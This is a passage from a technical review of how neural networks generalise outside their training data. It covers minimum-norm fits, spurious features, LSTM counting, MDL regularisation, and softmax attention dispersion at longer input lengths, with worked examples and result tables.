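Developers can also build such knowledge into a transformer's attention. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) added a trainable mask to the attention scores, with starting values that discouraged interactions the task did not need. When the task was to multiply two inputs and the training data lacked one combination, an ordinary transformer scored 100% on the combinations in the training data and 0% on the missing one, averaged over five runs. With the mask, it scored 100% on both. Building the same pattern into the starting query and key weights left the score on the missing combination at 0%, because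 training soon erased the pattern. The mask did not fully solve a task with continuous outputs, where it reduced the error on missing inputs from about 15 to 5.4.

### Inputs with more than two values

The lowest-degree preference is much less reliable when inputs can have more than two values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1. At least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1 in every training example, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 was again a perfect fit. With a moderate learning rate and no weight decay, the network instead came close to

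½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree four. The table compares the two fits on the pairs that never occurred in training.

| (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Linear fit | Degree-four fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The degree-four fit is closer to the correct output on every missing pair, but exactly right on only one. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients had not converged after six million steps, though they too seemed to be approaching a fit of at least degree two.

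Random features models can also lose the preference. Pushkin and colleagues consider a target that always equals 1, with x₁ fixed at 1 in training. When each of the other inputs takes at least three values, a model whose units compute (1 + z)² approaches 3/5 + (2/5)x₁ instead of the constant 1.

This happens because each unit also contains the terms wⱼ²xⱼ². For inputs of 1 and −1, xⱼ² is always 1, so these terms only add to the constant. When inputs take three or more values, the terms vary between examples and have to cancel across units, which increases the norm needed to represent a constant. For large d, a constant p needs a squared norm of about p²d/6 and a term q·x₁ needs about q²d/4. Minimising the total subject to p + q = 1 gives p = 3/5 and q = 2/5.

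Pushkin and colleagues prove that the preference returns for random features if the input values are encoded as complex numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle, of which 1 and −1 are the simplest case. For suitable polynomial activations, it also returns for any real inputs as the random incoming weights shrink towards zero.

### A misleading feature

Two features can both vary in training and still leave the rule undetermined if they always vary together. Suppose a label y is 1 or −1. A reliable feature always equals y, and a misleading feature equals 3y in training but can equal −3y later. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ on these features fits every training label exactly when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

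The minimum-L2 solution is (0.1, 0.3). When the misleading feature flips on an example with label 1, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the predicted label is wrong. The minimum-L1 solution is (0, 1/3), which scores −1 on the same example. The generalising solution is (1, 0), which scores 1 but has the largest L1 and L2 norms of the three. The maximum-L2-margin classifier has the same direction as the minimum-L2 solution, so it also misclassifies this example.

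Both norms favour the misleading feature because it is larger. If its size is s instead of 3, the minimum-L2 solution is (1, s)/(1 + s²), and its score after a flip is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which is positive only when s is less than 1. In that case the minimum-L1 solution is (1, 0), which is the right rule. When the features have equal size (s = 1), the L2 solution scores zero and several solutions share the minimum L1 norm. Rescaling the inputs to the same size therefore removes the preference for the misleading feature without creating one for the reliable feature.

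### Penalty strength and reliance

A single example in which the features disagree fixes the weights at (1, 0) if the model fits it exactly. A penalty can still give the misleading feature a nonzero weight. Suppose the misleading feature has the wrong sign in 5% of a very large training set, and training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared L2 norm.

| Strength λ | Reliable weight | Misleading weight | Score after a flip |
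|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.34 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The weight on the misleading feature first rises with λ, because that feature is larger and can fit most labels with a small penalty. A very strong penalty then shrinks both weights towards zero.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found the same pattern in linear regression with many features and noisy labels. They replaced the reliable features of an input with those of an unrelated one and measured the covariance between the model's output on the altered input and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the misleading features. With more examples than weights and no penalty, it is zero on average over the label noise. It grows as the penalty increases from zero,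 then returns to zero as the penalty becomes very large.

They also proved that, with enough data and reliable features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, the penalty with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in the range where reliance on the misleading features is still growing. Those features help predict the label as long as the correlation holds. A developer who tunes λ on held-out data from that distribution will therefore choose a penalty that makes the model rely on them.

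Overparameterisation can have a similar effect without any penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a random features model with far more units than examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength

(2d/n) × (ν/μ²) + (2d/(μ²p)) × λ.

Here 2d is the number of input features, n the number of examples and p the number of units, while μ² and ν measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation. The first term stays positive when λ = 0. In the paper's simulation with 800 features and 2,000 examples, tanh units gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the misleading features. It hardly relied on them with nearly linear units, which gave an effective penalty of about 0.005. A trained two-layer ReLU network also relied on misleading colours and backgrounds in images when the penalty was close to zero.

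A network can learn a misleading feature first if it is simpler, even if it is no larger than the others. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer ReLU network trained on data where the correct label is −x₁x₂ and a third input of the same size, x₃, usually equals the label. They proved that, when trained on small random batches, the network learns x₃ first, and exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the majority of examples, in which x₃ equals the label, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the network learns the product x₁x₂ more slowly.

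If the share of examples where x₃ is wrong shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where x₃ is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the product if x₃ were uninformative. Early evidence suggests that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the product but also keeps the part that uses x₃.

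### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

A change in the inputs does not always hurt a minimum-norm solution. Under a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) analyses such shifts for minimum-L2 linear regression with noisy labels. It considers benign overfitting, where the model fits the noise exactly but its error on new data from the training distribution still approaches the best possible.

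This requires a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot and very many in which they vary a little. Let k be the number of high-variance directions, n the number of examples and R the effective number of low-variance directions. Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of the first group by α and that of the second by β. Leaving out constants, the error from fitting the noise changes from k/n + n/R to

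α(k/n) + β(n/R).

The shift lowers this error when α and β are both below 1 and raises it when both are above 1. When one is above 1 and the other below, the effect depends on the degree of overparameterisation. The next table uses k = 10, n = 100, α = 2 and β = 0.1.

| Effective low-variance directions R | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

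With R = 200, most of the error comes from the low-variance directions, so reducing their variance lowers the error. With R = 10,000, those directions contribute little to the error, and the larger variation in the others increases it. The error after the shift is still lower with R = 10,000 than with R = 200, and Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more overparameterisation makes the solution more robust to shifts in the low-variance directions.

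Their image experiments agreed with this analysis. Blurring the test images, which reduces their variance, improved the accuracy of minimum-norm linear classifiers. Adding random noise, which increases the variance in many weak directions, lowered it. Neural networks followed the theory when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, for instance 2,000 dimensions and 200 examples. With 20 dimensions, the error rose even under shifts that should have reduced it, whatever the width of the network, so having many weights was not enough for the linear theory to apply.

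These formulas cover only the error from fitting noise. If a feature is always zero in training, the minimum-L2 solution gives it zero weight. When that feature later varies, the squared error grows by its variance times the square of its true weight. Adding more training examples in which the feature is zero does not reduce this error.

### Minimum-L1 fits to noisy labels

Minimum-L1 solutions can fail even when the test inputs come from the training distribution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives an example in which the correct output is always zero and the labels contain only noise, with variance σ². One feature is 1 or −1, and all the others are s or −s, where s is less than 1. With more than 2n·2ⁿ independent features for n examples, the minimum-L1 solution has an excess error of at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5.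 This lower bound grows with n, while a model that always outputs zero has no excess error.

With so many features, every pattern of signs across the training examples is likely to appear as one of the small features. To fit residuals of 3 and 1 on two examples, for instance, the model can add 2 times the pattern (1, 1) and 1 times the pattern (1, −1), which gives the weights an L1 norm of 3/s. In general, the smallest L1 norm that fits the residuals is the largest absolute residual divided by s, regardless of the other residuals.

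The weight on the large feature therefore minimises the largest residual. Suppose the large feature is 1 on four examples with labels 0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 3. The weight is the midpoint of the lowest and highest labels, 1.25, so one unusual label can move it a long way. If the features are instead Gaussian with the same variances, the L1 norm needed to fit the residuals depends on their root mean square. The weight is then close to an average of the labels, in which the noise largely cancels, and the minimum-L1 solution generalises well.

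This construction needs an unrealistic number of features, more than 60 billion for 30 examples. But in a simulation with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features, the minimum-L1 solution was also clearly worse than the minimum-L2 and minimum-L∞ ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that Lp norms with p above 1, which sum the p-th powers of the absolute weights, can avoid the problem if there are enough low-variance features to absorb the noise. The number needed rises as p approaches 1.

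L1 does much better when the labels are clean and the target uses few features. For this case, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* that the error on new data drops sharply as an L1-penalised model approaches an exact fit. Small changes in the penalty's strength can then greatly affect generalisation while the training error stays small.

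## Recurrent networks that must count beyond the training length

Sequences longer than any in training also contain situations absent from the training data. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. It can therefore process sequences of any length, but its output stays correct only if the state keeps updating correctly for more steps than training required. In this section, a solution generalises if it is also correct on these longer sequences.

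A common test is the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The network has to predict each next symbol. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b the rest of the string is determined, because there must be as many b's as a's, so the network has to count to predict where the string ends.

### How an LSTM counts

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a memory cell c, which it updates at each step by the rule

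new c = f × old c + i × g.

The forget gate f and the input gate i are sigmoids, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so they lie between 0 and 1. The candidate g is a hyperbolic tangent, so it lies between −1 and 1. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed how these parts make a counter. If f and i are both 1, and g is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. This count returns to zero exactly when the string should end. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network, cannot count this way because its state stays between −1 and 1.

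A sigmoid comes close to 1 only when its input z is large, and the gate is then called saturated. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) studies an idealised LSTM whose gates are exact steps, either 0 or 1. In an ordinary LSTM the forget gate is always slightly below 1, so the count leaks a little at every step (attention has a related difficulty, because its scores must grow with the length of the input). If the a's and b's still add and subtract exactly 1, the cell ends a string at

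−(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f),

which is close to −n²(1 − f) while the leak is small. With f = 0.9999, the final count is −0.04 for n = 21, −0.5 for n = 73 and −194 for n = 1,500. A network that treats any count below one half as zero would first end a string too early at n = 71. Nothing in training strings of up to 21 a's would reveal the problem.

Trained networks fail in a similar way. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings with n up to 100, and it gave correct answers up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected the correct string and accepted one with an extra b. They explain that the gates were not fully saturated, so an a might add 0.99 to the count while a b subtracts only 0.98.

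In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten LSTMs on balanced bracket strings of up to 50 symbols. All ten were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols, but none got any string of 1,000 symbols entirely right. Saturated gates were rare, and longer training did not produce a network that could handle the long strings. These runs used no weight penalty, so a penalty cannot have caused the failures.

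### A hand-built network and 3,360 trained ones

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) asked in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* whether standard training objectives favour the exact counter. They built one by hand, using Weiss and colleagues' method, and compared it with trained LSTMs of the same size.

The hand-built network has three memory cells, two that hold the constant 1 and one that holds the count. Weights of 127 and −127 push *g* to 1 for an *a* and to −1 for a *b*. Biases of 127 saturate the input and forget gates, so the leak per step is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶. An output gate with weights of 254 and biases of −127 exposes one cell at a time, depending on the current symbol. When the symbol is a *b* and the count is zero, no signal reaches the output layer, and its biases predict the end of the string.

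Lan and colleagues drew training strings at random, with a probability of 0.7 that another a follows and 0.3 that the a's stop. They trained every combination of four training set sizes, five random seeds, two kinds of starting weights, four dropout rates and three early-stopping rules, each with no penalty or with an L1 or L2 penalty of strength 0.1, 0.5 or 1. This gives 3,360 configurations, of which 480 had no penalty. (Dropout switches off random units during training, and early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out validation strings stops improving.)

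The network selected for having the lowest validation loss was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was right on every string up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, as a leaking counter would. On all strings up to n = 1,500 it scored 77.3%, against 100% for the hand-built network. This score counts each prediction after the first b separately, so a network can do fairly well while getting the end of most strings wrong.

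The selected network came from a run with early stopping and no penalty. None of the penalised runs had a lower validation loss, though some may have counted further. The validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71, but Lan and colleagues weighted them by their probability. The shortest string therefore had about 39 million times the weight of the longest, and a network's ability to count to 71 had practically no effect on whether it was selected.

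### What the penalised losses say about the counter

The next table compares both networks on several objectives. Cross-entropy is the training loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct next symbols. The last row is an alternative to L1 and L2, described below.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
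| With L1 penalty, strength 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Lan and colleagues moved each network's weights along two random directions and evaluated a grid of 51 by 51 points. These values are the lowest they found on each grid, not the values at the networks themselves. The squared weights of the hand-built network add up to about 404,000, so its own L2 term at strength 0.1 is about 40,400. With either penalty, the objective is much lower for the trained network, even though the two networks fit the training data equally well.

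This comparison leaves open whether a network with smaller weights could count perfectly. The value 127 is much larger than necessary. In the 32-bit arithmetic usual for neural networks, a sigmoid with input 20 already rounds to exactly 1. Replacing 127 with 20 and 254 with 40 keeps the counter exact and reduces the sum of squares to about 11,000. The input gate does not need to be saturated either, since it scales the a's and b's equally. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that better optima with perfect performance could exist elsewhere, though they think it unlikely. Their plots along random directions were very unlikely to reveal this solution, because reaching it requires shrinking all the large weights together.

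The penalties were also very strong, with none weaker than 0.1 in the grid. An LSTM with all its weights at zero gives each of the three possible symbols a probability of one third. Its cross-entropy is 1.10 and its penalty is zero, so at strength 0.1 its L2-penalised loss is 1.10, far below the 42.3 in the table. The network that minimises the objective at this strength must therefore have a sum of squared weights of at most 11. The experiment shows that under strong penalties, neither the exact counter nor the trained network minimises the objective.

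A simplified calculation suggests what weaker penalties would do. Suppose everything in the counter is exact except the forget gate, the leak, 1 − f, is added to the training loss, and the penalty is λz², where z is the gate's bias. Each increase of 1 in z cuts the leak by a factor of about e, so the benefit of further increases shrinks exponentially while the penalty keeps growing.

| Strength λ | Best bias z | Leak per step | Right up to about |
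|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.7 | 0.009 | n = 7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 | 0.00017 | n = 53 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 12.9 | 0.0000026 | n = 440 |

Making the penalty a hundred times weaker extends the count only seven or eight times. Progress is also slow without a penalty. In the same model, unpenalised gradient descent shrinks the leak roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so counting ten times as far takes about a hundred times as many steps. As in edge counting, it also matters whether the penalty includes the biases. If it excludes them, a saturated forget gate incurs no penalty, because the hand-built network saturates that gate through its biases alone.

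### Information and magnitude

Lan and colleagues propose replacing the norm with minimum description length (MDL), which selects the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the model and the data given the model. The second part is the cross-entropy in bits, summed over the data. Memorising chance patterns in the training sample shortens the second part but lengthens the first, so it reduces the total only if it saves more bits than it adds.

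The first part requires a code for the weights. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The sign takes one bit, and the numerator and denominator each take 2m + 1 bits, where m is the number of binary digits in that number. The extra bits mark where each number ends. The weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | Squared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |
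| 0.337 | 337/1000 | 41 | 0.11 |

The weight 127 is far more complex than 0.337 under the L2 norm but simpler under MDL. The MDL code also explains why the weight is 127 rather than 128, which has one more binary digit and would take two more bits to encode.

A small weight can store a lot of information in its digits. One known construction encodes a list of binary digits w₁, w₂, w₃, … as the sum of (2wᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ. For example, the list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Every list gives a different number below 1, so with unlimited precision one weight could store an entire training set while its L2 penalty stayed below λ. In the fraction code, by contrast, each further digit in the list adds about 8 bits to the weight's encoding. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably not find such precise weights. The example therefore shows that a norm doesn't measure information,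 but not that trained networks store information this way.

In their plots, MDL was lowest exactly at the hand-built network, but this is weak evidence for MDL. Most of that network's weights are zero or whole numbers, and a random step turns many of them into long fractions. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore have a shorter code than the networks around it. The comparison with the trained network is also weak evidence, because gradient descent does not favour short fractions, and rounding the trained weights might have shortened their code considerably without changing the predictions much.

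MDL also depends on the choice of code, which the data do not determine. With a code that gives every weight 32 bits, 127 and 0.337 would be equally complex. Using the fraction code amounts to assuming that correct rules use simple ratios, which suits counting because each b must cancel one a.

### Six languages and three experiments

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested MDL more widely. They used six artificial languages:

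- aⁿbⁿ
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters
- Dyck-1, balanced strings of one type of bracket
- Dyck-2, the same with two types, where the network must remember the order of the open brackets
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

For each language, the search started from a recurrent network that predicted the true probabilities perfectly or almost perfectly. If an objective is suitable, the search should end at a network at least as good. In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the weights and architecture of networks and kept the networks with better scores. The second experiment allowed changes only to the weights and biases. The third used gradient descent, which can't minimise the MDL objective because description length changes in jumps as the weights change.

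The table shows the percentage by which cross-entropy on test strings exceeded the best possible value. The first number in each cell is for architecture search and the second is for a fixed architecture.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
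| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| English fragment | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

MDL did best or tied for best in every row. Its advantage was largest on the more complex languages and when the architecture could change. In the search on aⁿbⁿ, for example, the network selected with L2 had a sum of squared weights of 2.9, against 15 for the perfect network, but it took 600 bits to describe instead of 139. The L2 network fitted the training sample better than the true probabilities do, and its test loss was 11.4% above the optimum. It was able to grow because many small weights add little to the L2 penalty.

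With a fixed architecture, the methods nearly tied on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The L2 network for aⁿbⁿ had a sum of squared weights of 4.4, again much less than the perfect network's 15, and was only 0.1% from the optimum. So a network with a smaller norm than the perfect one can do almost as well on this test.

Neither result is much evidence about long strings. Only the tests for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ went beyond the training lengths, adding 1,000 larger values of n. Abudy and colleagues weighted all test strings by their probability, and strings with n above 20 make up less than 0.1% of the total weight, so a network could predict them rather badly and still appear to tie. For the Dyck languages, training strings could have up to 200 symbols, while test strings had at most 10.

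The size of the larger gaps also depends on how zero probabilities were handled. Some networks gave a correct symbol zero probability, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such error adds about 33 bits to the loss. This affects the 11.4% for L2 on aⁿbⁿ, most of the other large gaps, and MDL's 2.0% on the English fragment.

MDL did not always keep the perfect solution. On Dyck-2, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with an imperfect one of 327 bits. The smaller network needed only about 9 more bits to describe the training data, so the total description length fell from 2,701 to 2,457 bits. When the training sample is small, an approximate solution can have a shorter total description than a given exact one.

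Gradient descent from the perfect weights made the test results worse with either penalty. On Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% without a penalty. Abudy and colleagues used a penalty strength of 1 and list a single random seed. Training on aⁿbⁿ with L2 lowered the sum of squares only from 719 to 708, so it probably stopped long before reaching a minimum. These results are good evidence that strong penalties push weights away from a perfect solution, but they don't show where weak penalties would lead from ordinary starting weights.

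### Recurrent networks that do extrapolate

Some recurrent networks trained without a regularisation penalty learn rules that hold at every sequence length. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear network. At each step, the network's state s becomes As + Bx, where x is the new input, and its output is Cs. An input from j steps ago therefore adds CAʲB times its value to the output.

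The correct rule in their problem is to output the latest input times a constant w and ignore all earlier inputs. Fitting training sequences of length k requires CB = w and CAʲB = 0 for j from 1 to k − 1. If k is larger than the number d of entries in the state, CAʲB must also be zero for every larger j. If k is at most d, some networks that fit the training data perfectly fail on longer sequences. For example, A can shift the entries of the state cyclically by one place. With d = 30 and k = 5, such a network can fit all the training data, but every input reappears in the output 30 steps later.

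Gradient descent avoids such solutions if A starts symmetric and B starts equal to the transpose of C. These symmetries persist throughout training. Suppose the loss reaches zero, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of A and uᵢ the components of B along its eigenvectors. For any j,

CAʲB = Σ uᵢ²λᵢʲ.

For j = 2 every term is non-negative, and the terms must sum to zero to fit the training data. Each uᵢλᵢ is therefore zero, so CAʲB is zero for all j ≥ 1, including those beyond the training length.

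The theorem also assumes unlimited training data with uncorrelated inputs, a positive w and sequences of at least three inputs. The training loss must be exactly zero. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues describe a symmetric network whose response to an input from j steps ago is δ × 2ʲ. With δ = 0.001 and training sequences of length k = 3, its training loss is about 0.00002, but an input from 20 steps ago contributes more than 1,000 times its value to the output.

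A norm penalty would help in this problem, because the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm has A = 0, which ignores all earlier inputs, while the ring has a much larger norm. In the experiments, gradient descent found solutions that extrapolated, but they typically had a non-zero A and so were not the minimum-norm solution. LSTMs and GRUs trained on sequences of length 5 also extrapolated, but were tested only up to length 15.

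Counting requires memory, which Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues cover in a follow-up paper, *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022). In their setup, a second linear network, the teacher, generates the correct outputs. They proved that under similar assumptions the trained network matches the teacher at every length if the training length k is more than twice the number of entries in the teacher's state. A teacher that keeps a running count needs only one entry, which it multiplies by 1 at each step, so training sequences of three inputs are enough.

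In this case, the uᵢ² add up to 1, so they act as probabilities. Fitting the data requires the eigenvalues to have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 under these probabilities. Their variance is therefore zero, so every eigenvalue that affects the output equals 1, and the network counts exactly.

Here, the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm is also an exact counter. Let p be the product of the Euclidean norms of B and C. CB = 1 requires p to be at least 1, and CAB = 1 requires A to have a Frobenius norm of at least 1/p. The sum of all squared weights is therefore at least 2p + 1/p². This bound is lowest at p = 1, and only an exact counter reaches that minimum. A linear network needs only a weight of 1 to keep its count, whereas an LSTM needs a large input to its forget gate to bring the gate near 1. The same penalty can therefore favour counting in one architecture and work against it in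 another.

As in the two-weight example, a penalty of fixed strength prevents an exact fit, so the network no longer counts exactly. For a network with a one-entry state, ten inputs per sequence and a penalty strength of 0.01, minimising the squared errors of the ten responses plus the penalty gives A ≈ 1.0004 and CB ≈ 0.997. Each of the ten inputs then counts for nearly 1, but an input from 1,000 steps ago counts for about 1.5 instead of 1.

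Experiments by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues agreed with the theorem, and GRUs showed a similar threshold. With a teacher GRU of state size 10, a student trained on sequences of length 30 failed on longer ones, while one trained on length 60 succeeded. However, the theory assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact numerical output. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023), El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde trained single-cell linear networks on a bracket task with class labels. These networks generally did not meet the conditions that the paper proves are necessary and sufficient for exact counting.

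The choice of training sequences can also determine whether training finds a solution that generalises. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied linear recurrent networks with a diagonal transition matrix A and a finite training set. When the final inputs of each sequence are small, the entries of A that start near zero grow one after another, and training tends to find a solution that uses few of them. Sequences with large final inputs make many entries grow at once. Slutzky and colleagues proved that adding such sequences to the training set, even with correct labels, can stop the trained network from generalising.

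### Parity and unexplored states

A task that needs only a few distinct states is easier to extend to longer sequences than counting is. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd. Without a regularisation penalty, networks trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols could remain correct at length 10,000.

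Early in training, the network had a separate internal state for almost every training sequence. States that required the same outputs for all continuations then began to merge. Once enough had merged, every new symbol led back to an existing state, and the network was correct at every length. This happened only with enough training data and small enough starting weights. Other networks also fitted all the training sequences but performed at chance level on sequences of length 100.

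A network can track parity with two states, even and odd, but to recognise aⁿbⁿ it needs a different state for every possible count. Merging these states into a finite set would lose the count, so state merging does not explain how a network could learn to count without limit.

Exposing the network to more states during training can help where a penalty does not. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes failures on long sequences to states that never occurred in training. The network performed well at lengths of up to 32,000 after about 100 further training steps in which sequences started from states reached on other sequences instead of from zero.

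## Attention over inputs longer than those in training

Each position in a transformer reads directly from other positions through attention, rather than from a fixed-size state carried from step to step, so attention has more positions to select from when the input is longer. In this section, a solution generalises if it is also correct on inputs with more items than any in training.

An attention head multiplies each item's vector x by trained weight matrices to get a key Kx and a value Vx. It also computes a query Qy from the vector y of the position that is reading. An item's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax function turns the scores e₁, …, eₙ into shares that add up to 1:

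share of item i = exp(eᵢ/θ) / (exp(e₁/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ)).

The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares. The temperature θ is normally 1, and lowering it concentrates attention on the items with the highest scores.

### Why attention spreads out

Suppose the scores always lie between m and M, and θ is 1. The numerator of a share is then at most exp(M), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m), so

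share ≤ (1/n) × exp(M − m).

Swapping m and M gives a lower bound of the same form, so every share shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and call the effect dispersion.

They also prove that the scores stay bounded in any transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors. The feedforward layers are continuous functions, so they map a bounded region to a bounded region. The attention layers output weighted averages, which stay within the region the values span. The limits m and M therefore hold at every input length, and with fixed weights, all heads that attend to the whole input must disperse their attention once the input grows long enough. The theorem does not cover position information that grows without limit, or scores multiplied by a function of n.

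Dispersion eventually causes errors. Suppose a network must report the largest item in a list that contains one 9 and many 3s. As the 9's share of the attention approaches zero, the head's output approaches its output for a list of only 3s. At finite precision the two outputs become identical, so the network gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong on one of them.

How soon this happens depends on the gap between the scores. If one item scores g higher than the other n − 1, which all have equal scores, its share is

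exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1).

For softmax attention to give one of n items 90% of the weight, that item's score must exceed the other scores, assumed equal, by ln(9(n − 1)). This gap is 4.9 for 16 items and 9.1 for 1,024. If the gap stays at 4.9, the item gets only about 12% of the weight among 1,024 items.

Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference averaged 5.7 across the heads, with a maximum of 14.8. At that length, a head with the average difference can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. A head with the maximum difference could give one token up to 99.8%, and this limit would fall to 50% only at about 2.6 million tokens.

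### What a norm penalty does to the gap

Larger gaps require larger weights. Veličković and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

2 × σ(Q) × σ(K) × ‖y‖ × (largest ‖x‖),

where σ is a matrix's largest singular value. Normalisation layers often fix the lengths of x and y, which leaves only the weight matrices to widen the gap. Since 2σ(Q)σ(K) is at most σ(Q)² + σ(K)², the sum of the squared weights in Q and K must grow at least in proportion to the gap.

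A simplified calculation shows which gap an L2 penalty favours. It treats the share as the probability of the correct answer, so the training loss is −ln(share), and it sets the penalty to λ times the gap. The sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest when the total attention on the other items equals λ. The table gives the result for training on 16 items.

| Strength λ | Best gap | Share at 16 items | Share at 1,024 | Share at 16,384 |
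|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 90% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 99% | 59% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 9.6 | 99.9% | 94% | 48% |
| 0.0001 | 11.9 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The penalty favours a gap just large enough for the training length, because widening it further barely lowers the training loss. Weakening the penalty tenfold keeps attention sharp on inputs about ten times as long. The same change gives a smaller gain in length for the LSTM's leaking count.

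Removing the penalty does not solve the problem. The gap then keeps growing during training, but ever more slowly, and it is still finite when training stops, so it fails on a long enough input. Veličković and colleagues also suggest that errors in the training labels can limit the gap, because a very confident network incurs a large loss on each wrong label.

### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion in a trained network with a single attention head between small feedforward networks. The input was a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and the task was to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items with an L2 penalty of strength 0.001.

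| Items | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy, adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 72.5% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

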